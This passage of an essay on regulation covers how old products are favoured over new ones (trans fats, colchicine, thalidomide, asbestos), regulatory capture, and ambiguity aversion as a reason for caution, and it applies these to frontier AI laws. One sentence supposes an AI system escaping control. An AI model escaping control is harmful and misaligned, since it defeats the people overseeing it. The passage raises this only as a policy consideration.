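Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, reached American kitchens in 1911. Food companies treated them as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) because people had eaten them for decades. Researchers linked trans fats to heart disease in the 1990s, but the FDA did not end the oils' GRAS status until 2015, and it then gave most manufacturers three years to comply. Government scientists estimated that removing the remaining trans fats would prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths a year. Even at the lower figure, a 20-year delay would mean 60,000 preventable deaths.

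Millions of people had eaten these oils daily without anyone noticing the harm, because heart disease is so common that the extra deaths did not stand out. Long use can reveal a poison that acts quickly or causes a rare disease, but it is unlikely to reveal one that makes a common disease slightly more common. The oils began as a substitute for butter and lard, and in the 1980s health campaigners urged restaurants to use them instead of beef fat. They are a harmful exception to Huber's rule that new products are safer than the ones they replace.

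In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make GRAS notices compulsory. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) explains that the proposal would still favour older substances. Widely eaten natural ingredients from before 1958 would be exempt. For other substances already on sale, companies would have a year to file a short form without the safety data. A new substance would generally need a full notice, though a company could start selling it before filing. The FDA says its proposal does not amount to advance approval, and some commentators doubt it has the authority to demand notices. The FDA expects the change to cost about $10.5 million a year but could not quantify the benefits. It set 9 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

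The agency has also re-examined some old ingredients. JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* reports that the agency asked for information about BHA, a preservative listed as GRAS for decades. In January 2025 the agency used the Delaney clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in sweets and medicines that had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, although it said the dye does not cause tumours in people in the same way. It had banned the dye in cosmetics on similar evidence in 1990. Food use continued for another 35 years because the food approval was permanent, while the cosmetics approval had been provisional.

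Later in 2025 the government asked food companies to voluntarily stop using six other petroleum-based dyes by the end of 2026, and the FDA approved several colours from natural sources. In February 2026 the agency began to let companies claim "no artificial colors" on foods without petroleum-based dyes, even if they contain other dyes. These changes tighten the rules on old synthetic dyes, but they also strengthen the preference for natural ingredients that Ames and his colleagues criticised.

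### Old drugs that nobody had tested

American drug law has two cut-off dates. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Drugs already on sale could stay on the market if their labels kept the same claims as before. In 1962 Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

This time the government went back and checked older drugs that it had approved for safety since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products. It found that 2,225 were effective and 1,051 were not, with the rest still undecided. So nearly a third of the products failed the test that new drugs had to pass. Most of these were probably not dangerous in themselves, but a patient who takes an ineffective drug may go without one that works.

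Many drugs that had never gone through the approval process stayed on the market. One was colchicine, a gout treatment that doctors have extracted from the autumn crocus for centuries. In 2006 the FDA began a campaign to bring such drugs under approval, and URL Pharma tested colchicine in a trial of 184 patients. The company won approval in 2009, along with exclusive rights for three years for gout and seven for a rare inherited fever. The FDA then ordered other manufacturers to stop selling their unapproved versions. The price rose from about 9 cents a tablet to $4.85, or from about $66 a year to $3,540 for someone who took two tablets a day.

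The testing was useful, though critics of retroactive regulation often leave this out. A low dose of colchicine relieved gout attacks about as well as the traditional high dose, and 23 per cent of patients on it had diarrhoea, compared with 77 per cent on the high dose. The FDA also found reports of 117 people who had died while taking normal doses. About half of them had also taken clarithromycin, an antibiotic that slows the removal of colchicine from the body. Centuries of use had not revealed the best dose or this deadly interaction. The price rose because the law gave the company a monopoly in return for a fairly small trial. The government could have paid for the trial and let the other manufacturers stay in business once they met the same standard.

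### Peltzman's estimate and thalidomide

In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 rules had cost. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to estimate that about 41 a year would have appeared without the new law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to it. He concluded that consumers lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

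Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and that many of the missing ones might have been minor variations on existing drugs. The number also fell in other countries. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules cut the productivity of research by about half. That is a large effect, but Peltzman's method also attributed to regulation the part of the decline that the two countries shared. But Britain introduced drug safety checks in the 1960s too, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation in both countries.

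The best-known case for screening is thalidomide, a sedative that West German pharmacies sold from 1957. Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, when applications took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete and then asked about reports of nerve damage. She was still holding it up in November 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. The United States would have had roughly 16,000 at the West German rate per head.

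Thalidomide is an especially hard case for Huber's proposal to compare new products with the ones they replace. Its makers advertised it as a safer alternative to barbiturates, which killed many people by overdose, and it was less likely to kill that way. A regulator who compared the known risks would have had good reason to approve it, but the comparison would have failed because nobody had looked for birth defects.

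Kelsey kept thalidomide out under the safety rules of 1938, before Congress passed the 1962 effectiveness rules that Peltzman criticised. One can therefore believe both that screening new drugs for safety prevented a disaster and that the 1962 law did more harm than good. Assessing premise 2 means weighing the two cases separately, and thalidomide is strong evidence against the claim that novelty never warrants extra caution.

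### Chemicals already on the list

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 divided industrial chemicals by date more explicitly than any food or drug law. The EPA listed about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, which companies could keep selling unless the agency showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. Anyone who wanted to make a chemical not on the list faced a stricter rule and had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance. But the company did not have to test the chemical first, most notices contained no health data, and production could begin if the agency did not act within that period.

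The asbestos case showed how strongly the law protected old chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products. It expected the ban to prevent 148 to 202 deaths and cost $450 million to $800 million. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

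The judges had some reason for concern, since the EPA's own figures showed that the ban on asbestos pipe would cost at least $43 million for each life saved. They also faulted the agency for not properly weighing the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. This is the comparison Huber wanted, but here it protected an old product. Whether comparing risks favors the new product or the old one depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for 25 years.

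In 2016 Congress tightened the rules for both existing and new chemicals. It ordered the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals, dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, and made the agency reach a finding on each new chemical before anyone could sell it. Manufacturers soon complained about the rules for new chemicals. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported.

### Attempts to change the chemical law in 2026

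At a House hearing in January 2026, an industry witness said that the EPA had received 593 notices of new chemicals in 2015 and only 154 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). Another said that over 80 per cent of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and 60 per cent had lasted more than a year. Tracey Woodruff, a health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, answered that the EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016.

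Delay can deter a company even if it expects approval, so a high approval rate does not refute the complaint. But the fall in notices does not prove that the law caused it, just as the fall in new drugs did not prove Peltzman's case. The EPA also raised its fees sharply over the same period, and no witness offered a comparison as good as the one between American and British drug research.

Both houses of Congress drafted bills to relax the review of new chemicals. The House draft would limit a review to the uses the manufacturer names and let the EPA exempt chemicals that another developed country has approved (Bergeson & Campbell, *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2026). For existing chemicals, it would require the EPA to consider only hazards that are more likely than not to cause an unreasonable risk. The Senate draft makes no significant change to the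 review of existing chemicals (Marrapese, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026).

One clause in the Senate draft comes close to Huber's idea. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, it would exempt a new chemical that is less toxic than one already on the market, even if only marginally. This avoids the absurd result of excluding a safer substitute, but a chemical that does 5 per cent less harm per unit sold reduces total harm only if more than 95 per cent of its sales replace sales of the old one. The new chemical may also look less toxic, as thalidomide did, only because nobody has studied it for as long.

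Neither bill has passed. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge fees until 11 December 2026.

Meanwhile the courts made old chemicals harder to regulate again. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent long used to strip paint, finding that the agency had made legal errors and lacked substantial evidence. The solvent's fumes killed at least 85 Americans between 1980 and 2018, most of them at work. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as the most influential under the Act since the asbestos case.

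## Who gains when newcomers face stricter rules

A rule that keeps an old solvent or boiler in use while its replacements wait for approval also protects the company that owns it. Some economists think this protection is often the purpose of such rules.

### Why firms may want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic case that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry with enough influence could ask for a subsidy, but that would attract new firms that claim a share of it. Control over entry keeps those firms out. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion a year would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with anyone who then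 built a refinery.

Stigler's examples include rules that held back a new technology. When lorries began to compete with railways in the 1920s and 1930s, every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where railways carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from road transport, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Poor roads are a public-interest reason for stricter limits, since heavy lorries damage them, so the motives in Stigler's example were mixed.

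Many writers now call this theory "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A 2021 ProMarket retrospective finds that the theory does not explain well why regulation begins, because industries have opposed too many new rules for it to fit.

### How a limit on output can raise profits

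In "Polluters' Profits and Political Response" (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. They answered that a tax takes money from polluters, while a limit on output can make them richer.

Suppose 100 identical firms make a product that pollutes. A firm that makes *q* units pays 100 plus *q*², so its average cost per unit is lowest, at 20, when it makes 10 units. The price is 40 minus one-fiftieth of total output. Without regulation, each firm makes 10 units, the price is 20, and no firm earns more than a normal return. The government wants to cut output from 1,000 units to 800. It can tax each unit at 4, or it can limit each firm to 8 units and bar new firms.

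| | No rule | Tax of 4 per unit, after some firms have left | Limit of 8 units per firm, no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Price | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Profit per firm | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Output and price end up the same under the tax and the limit. But each firm loses 19 when the tax begins, and the losses continue until 20 firms have closed. Under the limit, the firms act like a cartel that the government enforces.

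The profit depends on barring entry. If newcomers could also make 8 units each, they would keep entering until the price fell to 20.5. There would then be about 122 firms, and output would rise back to 975. The limit must also not be too severe. In this example, firms gain from any cut of less than two-thirds, but a larger cut leaves them worse off than no regulation.

A government may have good reasons to prefer a limit to a tax. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, a comment on the original article, Yohe noted that research on regulation under uncertainty had already weakened the general case for taxes. So a government's choice of a limit doesn't prove that polluters asked for it.

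### Old industry and high-sulphur coal

The Clean Air Act fits the theory in several respects. Crandall's *An Acid Test for Congress?* attributes the clean air laws of the 1970s to a coalition of declining industrial regions, producers of high-sulphur coal and environmentalists. Factories were moving from the Northeast and Midwest to the South and West. Strict standards for new plants raised the cost of moving, while many old Midwestern power stations still emitted four or five times as much sulphur dioxide as the law allowed from a new station of the same size. Votes for strict controls came mainly from richer, slower-growing northern states. A 1978 EPA study estimated that the sulphur standard would raise electricity prices by as much as 11 per cent in the Southwest but only 0.3 per cent in the industrial Midwest.

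*Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* (Crandall, 1986) gives figures for eight industries, and in six of them factories in the southern and western "Sun Belt" spent more on air pollution control, relative to the value they added, than those in the North. Paper mills spent $10.81 per $1,000 of value added in the Sun Belt and $2.58 in the North. Growing regions have more new plants, so they would pay more under any rule for new plants, whatever the motive behind it. The figures are therefore consistent with northern politicians having designed the rules to slow the shift of industry southwards, but they don't establish it. Crandall allows that some of the gains may have been inadvertent, but argues that people defend such gains once they have them. One of the acid rain bills before Congress in 1984 would have required Pennsylvania, Ohio, Indiana and Illinois to make 42 per cent of the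 cuts in sulphur emissions, and Crandall doubted that their representatives would vote for it.

The scrubber requirement seems to be the clearest favour to a particular industry, because it gave utilities less reason to buy cleaner coal from far away. Ackerman and Hassler's 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* called the policy a multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulphur coal producers. According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, their earlier law review article claimed that the EPA's standard would cost consumers tens of billions of dollars and leave many populous areas with dirtier air than other standards would.

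Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that this criticism was aimed at the wrong rule. In 1978 the EPA had proposed that all new coal plants remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, but the standard it adopted in 1979 let plants with cleaner coal remove less and use a cheaper kind of scrubber. In the agency's model, national emissions in 1995 were 14 per cent lower than under the 1971 standard, and emissions were lower in every region. Smith and Randle were not neutral, since one worked for the EPA and the other used to. Their result for the Midwest also depended on the new scrubbers being as cheap as the agency expected. Still, a federal appeals court upheld the standard in full.

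The perverse effect was small by Crandall's own figures. National emissions in 1995 would have been 20.7 million tons under the 90 per cent rule and 20.5 million under the looser one, compared with 23.8 million under the old standard. Smith and Randle considered a gap of 200,000 tons between the adopted standard and another option to be within the model's margin of error. But the stricter rule would clearly have wasted money, because it cost $1.1 billion a year more for no extra benefit.

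Some supporters of scrubbers were probably sincere. When President Carter wanted power stations to switch from oil to coal, the EPA (1977) recommended scrubbers, saying that no other widely available process removed as much sulphur dioxide. *Regional Conflict and the Clean Air Act* found that party loyalty and ideas of fairness influenced how senators from states without coal voted. Environmentalists had no commercial interest in coal, though Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* noted that they would welcome any new obstacle to mining in the West.

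### Whether established firms made money

Rules can favour a region without raising the profits of its firms. In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, Pashigian looked for winners within industries by comparing 20 industries that spent heavily on pollution control with others that did not, before and after the major laws of the early 1970s. Between 1972 and 1977, small plants' share of the market in the high-cost industries fell from about 30 to 25 per cent. After allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules, he estimated that the share would have been about 32 per cent without environmental regulation. Large plants gained market share, but Pashigian could not tell whether they earned more than before or only lost less than small plants did.

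Share prices are a more direct test. If investors expect a rule to protect a company from competition, the company's shares should rise relative to the market when the rule becomes more likely. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied this method to the cotton-dust standard, which Huber criticised as too lenient. They examined the returns of 14 textile companies over 1980, the year the standard took effect, and concluded that some large companies gained from it. They also reported gains for smelting companies after a 1973 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to build new smelters in areas with clean air.

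Hughes, Magat and Ricks looked at the textile industry again in 1986, in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*. They studied 17 events in the history of the standard instead of one year. No single event had a clear effect, but together they suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or make no difference, and the larger cotton firms had no advantage. The later study is the better guide for textiles, because a year of share prices reflects a lot of news unrelated to dust. Smelters fit Buchanan and Tullock's theory more closely, because the ruling restricted only new plants.

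### Who pays to comply with AI laws

Many of the costs of complying with an AI law are fixed. A developer has to write a safety policy, test its models and employ people to deal with regulators, however many customers it has. If this costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. A law that covered both equally would help the larger company by driving the smaller one out.

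Several frontier AI laws avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Illinois's SB 315 sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same figure for its heaviest duties, which apply only to companies that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A start-up pays little until it grows, and once its annual revenue reaches $500 million, a cost of $5 million would be 1 per cent of that revenue. These laws burden established companies before newcomers, the opposite of what New Source Review did to power stations. Stigler expected politics to favour small firms in this way. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

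But revenue is a poor measure of danger. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A strict AI risk tolerance could hardly exempt developers with few customers, because poor sales don't make a system any safer if it escapes control. The thresholds in existing laws are therefore weak evidence about who would gain from a strict tolerance.

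A threshold based only on computing power can apply to a start-up before it has sold anything. It also applies to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $12.5 million in six years. But a newcomer that finds a more efficient way to train an equally capable model may stay below the threshold while its older rivals remain above it.

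Compulsory audits add another fixed cost. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct, though it would not have required developers to get audits. If few auditors qualified, those who did could charge more, and the higher price would burden start-ups most. Under SB 813, another California bill from that year, developers could choose to have their AI models certified by state-approved private bodies, which would give them a defence if someone sued them over an injury. A start-up could still sell an uncertified model, but it would lack that defence and might lose cautious customers.

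Of these measures, licensing is the most likely to protect established companies, and a strict AI tolerance amounts to licensing. The leading developers have more test results, more staff and better access to officials. Their advantage would be larger if models already on sale needed no licence. But in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, firms profit only from a moderate restriction, and nobody can currently show that a frontier model meets Russell's limit. A rule that stopped all new frontier models would save the leading companies the cost of training them, but investors value these companies largely for the models they have yet to build. Competition between existing models, including free downloadable ones, would also make it hard to raise prices. The leading companies would probably lose the most from such a rule.

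### What AI companies supported and opposed

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected him of wanting protection from competitors. But most of the leading companies did not welcome the bills that followed, which suggests that they did not generally want such protection.

SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. In 2026 OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444,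 which would protect a developer from liability for a catastrophe if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a large developer would have legal protection that a start-up lacked.

The companies and their leaders have made political donations along similar lines. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against separate state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

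Self-interest can explain nearly all of this. A company that objects to a bill saves the cost of complying if the bill fails, and a company that supports one may already do what it requires, as Anthropic largely did with SB 53, so the cost falls on its rivals. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made roughly this charge in 2025 when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. But a sincere company would also adopt safety practices before the law required them, then ask for a law to stop competitors from undercutting it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, before they had a market position to protect.

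A company would show its sincerity better by supporting a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. SB 53 is not such a rule, because it puts the same duties on Anthropic's largest rivals. In any case, the demand for a strict tolerance comes mainly from academics such as Russell, who have no AI models to sell. They may be mistaken, or self-serving in other ways, but Stigler's theory doesn't explain their motives.

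### Whether a rule that helps incumbents is a mistake

A rule can enrich established firms and still be worth having. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight kinds of policy, including taxes, permits and legal liability, and shows that governments can design all of them to be equally efficient, though they distribute the gains differently.

In the numerical example, the output limit gives firms a total profit of 2,800. Customers pay more and buy less, which costs them 3,600, so the economy loses 800 before counting the pollution. The limit cuts output by 200 units. If each unit does 10 worth of harm, the cut prevents 2,000 of harm and the limit is a good policy, but if each does only 2, the cut prevents 400 and the limit is a bad policy. The firms' profit is 2,800 either way, so it is not evidence of whether the limit is a good policy.

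Premise 2 of the consistency objection therefore needs evidence of harm to people overall, such as the estimates of extra pollution from exempt boilers. Evidence that incumbents profit is a good reason to check their claims about danger and helps explain how a bad rule survives. The example also suggests a remedy other than looser rules. A tax of 4 per unit cuts output by as much as the limit does, but the government collects 3,200 and the economy loses only 400. Similarly, a government that licensed frontier AI could tax the licence holders' extra profits or pay for start-ups' audits without accepting more risk.

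## Unknown probabilities as a reason for extra caution

Premise 2 of the consistency objection is that novelty does not warrant stricter treatment. A regulator can accept this and still treat a new product more strictly if she thinks it is probably more dangerous than the old one, because her reason is the expected harm. The difficult case is a new hazard with the same estimated harm as the old one, but where the estimate is much less certain. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*, and distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known. If ambiguity alone is a reason for caution, stricter treatment of a new hazard can be justified even when the expected deaths are the same.

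### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence that people care about ambiguity is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. There are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown proportion. People win $100 if they draw a ball of the colour they bet on. Most do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

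No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red seems to think its chance of red is below one half. Its chance of black would then be above one half, so she should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black, but she doesn't.

Ellsberg's second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each winning bet pays $100.

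| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly bet on red over black, but on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies the reverse, because both of its options include yellow. These choices also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two options pay the same in some event, that payment should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the last two, so it should not affect either choice.

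Ellsberg had mostly asked colleagues, but later experiments with prizes generally confirmed the pattern. Results are more mixed when people stand to lose money, and in some studies people then preferred the unknown odds. Ellsberg was more impressed that many careful people, including Savage, kept their choices after he showed them the contradiction.

### Three ways to decide

Under *expected utility*, the standard rule, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The rule requires a single probability for each outcome, so it cannot produce Ellsberg's choices.

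Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, replaced the single probability with a set of them. The decision-maker works out the expected utility of an option under every probability distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. She then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = min E_P[*u*(*f*)], taken over every *P* in the set *C*,

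where *u* is utility and E_P is the expected value if *P* is the true distribution. If *C* contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as expected utility. In Ellsberg's second example, it values a bet on red at about $33 and a bet on black at zero, but black or yellow at $67 and red or yellow at $33. These values match the common choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if she followed this rule. The most distinctive axiom is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. With the unknown urn, she might even prefer the mixture, because if a fair coin decides whether she bets on red or black, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains.

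Maxmin is very pessimistic. A milder rule, adapted from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the best case, giving the lowest expected value a weight of α and the highest a weight of 1 − α. Any α above one half produces Ellsberg's choices. Ellsberg preferred to mix the worst case with the best estimate, giving the estimate more weight as confidence in it grows.

Suppose a familiar hazard gives each exposed person a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. For a new hazard, the chance is either 1 or 19 in 100,000, and scientists consider the two equally likely. The average is also 10 in 100,000, so if a million people face each hazard, the expected toll from either is 100 deaths a year. A regulator who minimises expected deaths is indifferent between them. One who follows maxmin compares 190 deaths with 100 and treats the new hazard as nearly twice as bad. One who gives the worst case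 a weight of three-quarters and the best case a quarter counts the new hazard as 145 deaths.

Even maxmin does not justify unlimited strictness towards new hazards. If the new hazard's range were 1 to 9 in 100,000, a maxmin regulator would prefer it to the familiar one. She would also prefer nuclear power to coal if the only uncertainty were how many people Chernobyl killed, since coal is deadlier even on the highest estimate of those deaths.

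But the size of the premium depends heavily on which probabilities the regulator includes in the set. If one scientist suggests 100 in 100,000 and nobody can rule it out, maxmin treats the new hazard as ten times as bad as the old one, even if the other scientists find that figure barely possible. Ellsberg's rule is less sensitive to this because it also gives weight to the best estimate.

### Why losses come together

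A planner who maximizes expected utility and treats the even odds in the example as ordinary probabilities can still have a reason for caution. Among a million people, the familiar hazard will usually kill between 80 and 120 a year if the deaths are independent. The new hazard will kill either about 10 a year or about 190, because the same unknown probability applies to everyone. The standard deviation is about 10 deaths for the familiar hazard and about 91 for the new one.

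The planner remains indifferent if she counts every death equally, but she should prefer the familiar hazard if she thinks that the second hundred deaths in a year do more damage than the first, perhaps because hospitals cannot cope. If, for illustration, she measures harm by the square of the number of deaths, the expected harm is about 10,100 for the familiar hazard and 18,200 for the new one, a ratio of 1.8. This is close to the maxmin figure, but it comes from ordinary risk aversion.

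Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, use this effect to explain Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a bet pays $100 for each red ball in two draws, one from each of two urns. If half the balls in each urn are red, the chances of winning nothing, $100 and $200 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the urns instead share an unknown mixture, and every mixture is equally likely, each result has a chance of about 1/3. The average prize is $100 in both cases, but the unknown urns make the extremes more likely, so a risk-averse person avoids them. With a single draw, she would be indifferent. Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people learn caution from bundled risks, such as the many parts of a used car whose general condition they do not know, and then apply it to a single draw, where it may be a mistake.

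This defence suits regulators better than gamblers, because an agency that approves a pill decides for everyone who will take it, while a person deciding whether to take one pill faces something like a single draw. The argument also limits the premium for avoiding unknown probabilities. In the two-draw example, even a very risk-averse person should prefer the unknown urns to known urns with 42 or fewer red balls, so avoiding the unknown mixture is worth at most about $16 of an expected $100.

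The argument does not carry over to human extinction, because extinction can happen only once. If the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction within a century is 0.995 per cent. If the yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 or 19 in 100,000, the chance is 0.991 per cent. Not knowing the yearly figure makes the overall danger very slightly smaller, because extinction in one year rules it out in later years, and this lowers the total most when the yearly probability is high. A planner worried about extinction therefore needs some other reason for a novelty premium.

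### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

The usual objection to ambiguity aversion is that it counts the worst case twice, because the average already includes the bad possibilities in proportion to how likely they seem. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that she knows how little evidence supports her best estimate. She would trust it if she were betting pennies, but for high stakes she also wants to know how badly things could turn out if it is wrong. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think that she would do worse in the long run.

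Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, go further and deny that Savage's axioms are either necessary or sufficient for rationality. A conspiracy theorist can bet on his theories with perfect consistency. Conversely, someone with no evidence about an urn has no obvious duty to settle on 50 per cent. In their 2009 reply to defenders of ambiguity aversion, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Rejoinder*, concede part of this, since they accept that Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. (Bayesians assign a single probability to every possibility and revise it as evidence arrives.)

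These defences show that a thoughtful person may be ambiguity-averse with her own money, but the economist Kip Viscusi objects to governments doing the same with other people's safety. His *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991) describes a study in which people considered two cancer risks, one of 175 in 10 million and another that two equally good studies put at 150 and 200 in 10 million. People preferred the first, though Viscusi thinks they should have been indifferent. He also found that about two-thirds of consumers would refuse a product at any discount if its injury risk rose by 1 in 10,000, yet many would pay only modest amounts for much larger reductions in risk.

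Viscusi thinks that government copies these reactions instead of correcting them. Agencies often used the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range as their estimate of a risk, then added a safety margin. He reports that California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, multiplied the upper bound by a further 1,000 for reproductive risks. By that standard even vitamin A and caffeine would have needed warnings. Upper bounds exaggerate small and recently discovered risks most, because scientists usually know least about them. Meanwhile, large familiar risks such as a poor diet received little attention.

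Suppose an old pesticide is expected to kill 100 people a year, with an upper bound of 110, while a new one is expected to kill 50, with an upper bound of 150. An agency that ranks them by their upper bounds keeps the old pesticide, and 50 more people are expected to die each year. The agency may still be right to accept some extra expected deaths to avoid the worst case, but it should not hide that choice inside its estimate of the risk. Upper bounds also compound when they are multiplied together. If an agency calculates a risk by multiplying three factors and doubles each one to be safe, the result is eight times its best estimate.

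Another criticism is that ambiguity aversion leads to strange decisions when information arrives in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give several examples, one using Ellsberg's 90 balls. A woman who follows maxmin must choose between a bet on red or yellow, which she values at $33, and a bet on black or yellow, which she values at $67. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she must choose between red and black. After she updates every probability in her set, red has a chance of at least one third and black's chance could be zero, so she switches to red. Either way, she gets the same result as if she had bet on red or yellow, so if she foresees this, she will pay up to $33 not to hear the answer.

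She can avoid this by sticking to her original plan and betting on black. But then a prize for yellow affects her choice even though she knows the ball is not yellow. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version, she can pay a fee in advance to add that prize. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't, although she can no longer recover the fee or win the prize. Some theorists restore consistency by having her discard the probabilities that cause the conflict, but then she draws different conclusions from the same evidence depending on her earlier plans.

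This is a serious problem for an agency because it typically learns about a product over many years. It is hard to recommend a rule under which a regulator might pay to avoid seeing a safety study. The problem does not discredit every response to ambiguity, though. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exclude some rival theories from their criticism, and a planner who is merely averse to correlated losses has none of these difficulties.

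Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they wrongly apply a habit from ordinary life to an urn that nobody has rigged. In ordinary life, it is wise to be suspicious of somebody who offers a bet on unknown odds, because they may have fixed them. A regulator does face an interested party, since the manufacturer usually knows more about its product than the agency does and decides which tests to run and, within the law, which results to submit. If the manufacturer could have reduced the uncertainty cheaply and did not, the regulator has reason to suspect that the results would have been unfavourable. This supports making applicants produce evidence, but not penalising a product for uncertainty that no affordable test could remove.

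### Ambiguity on both sides

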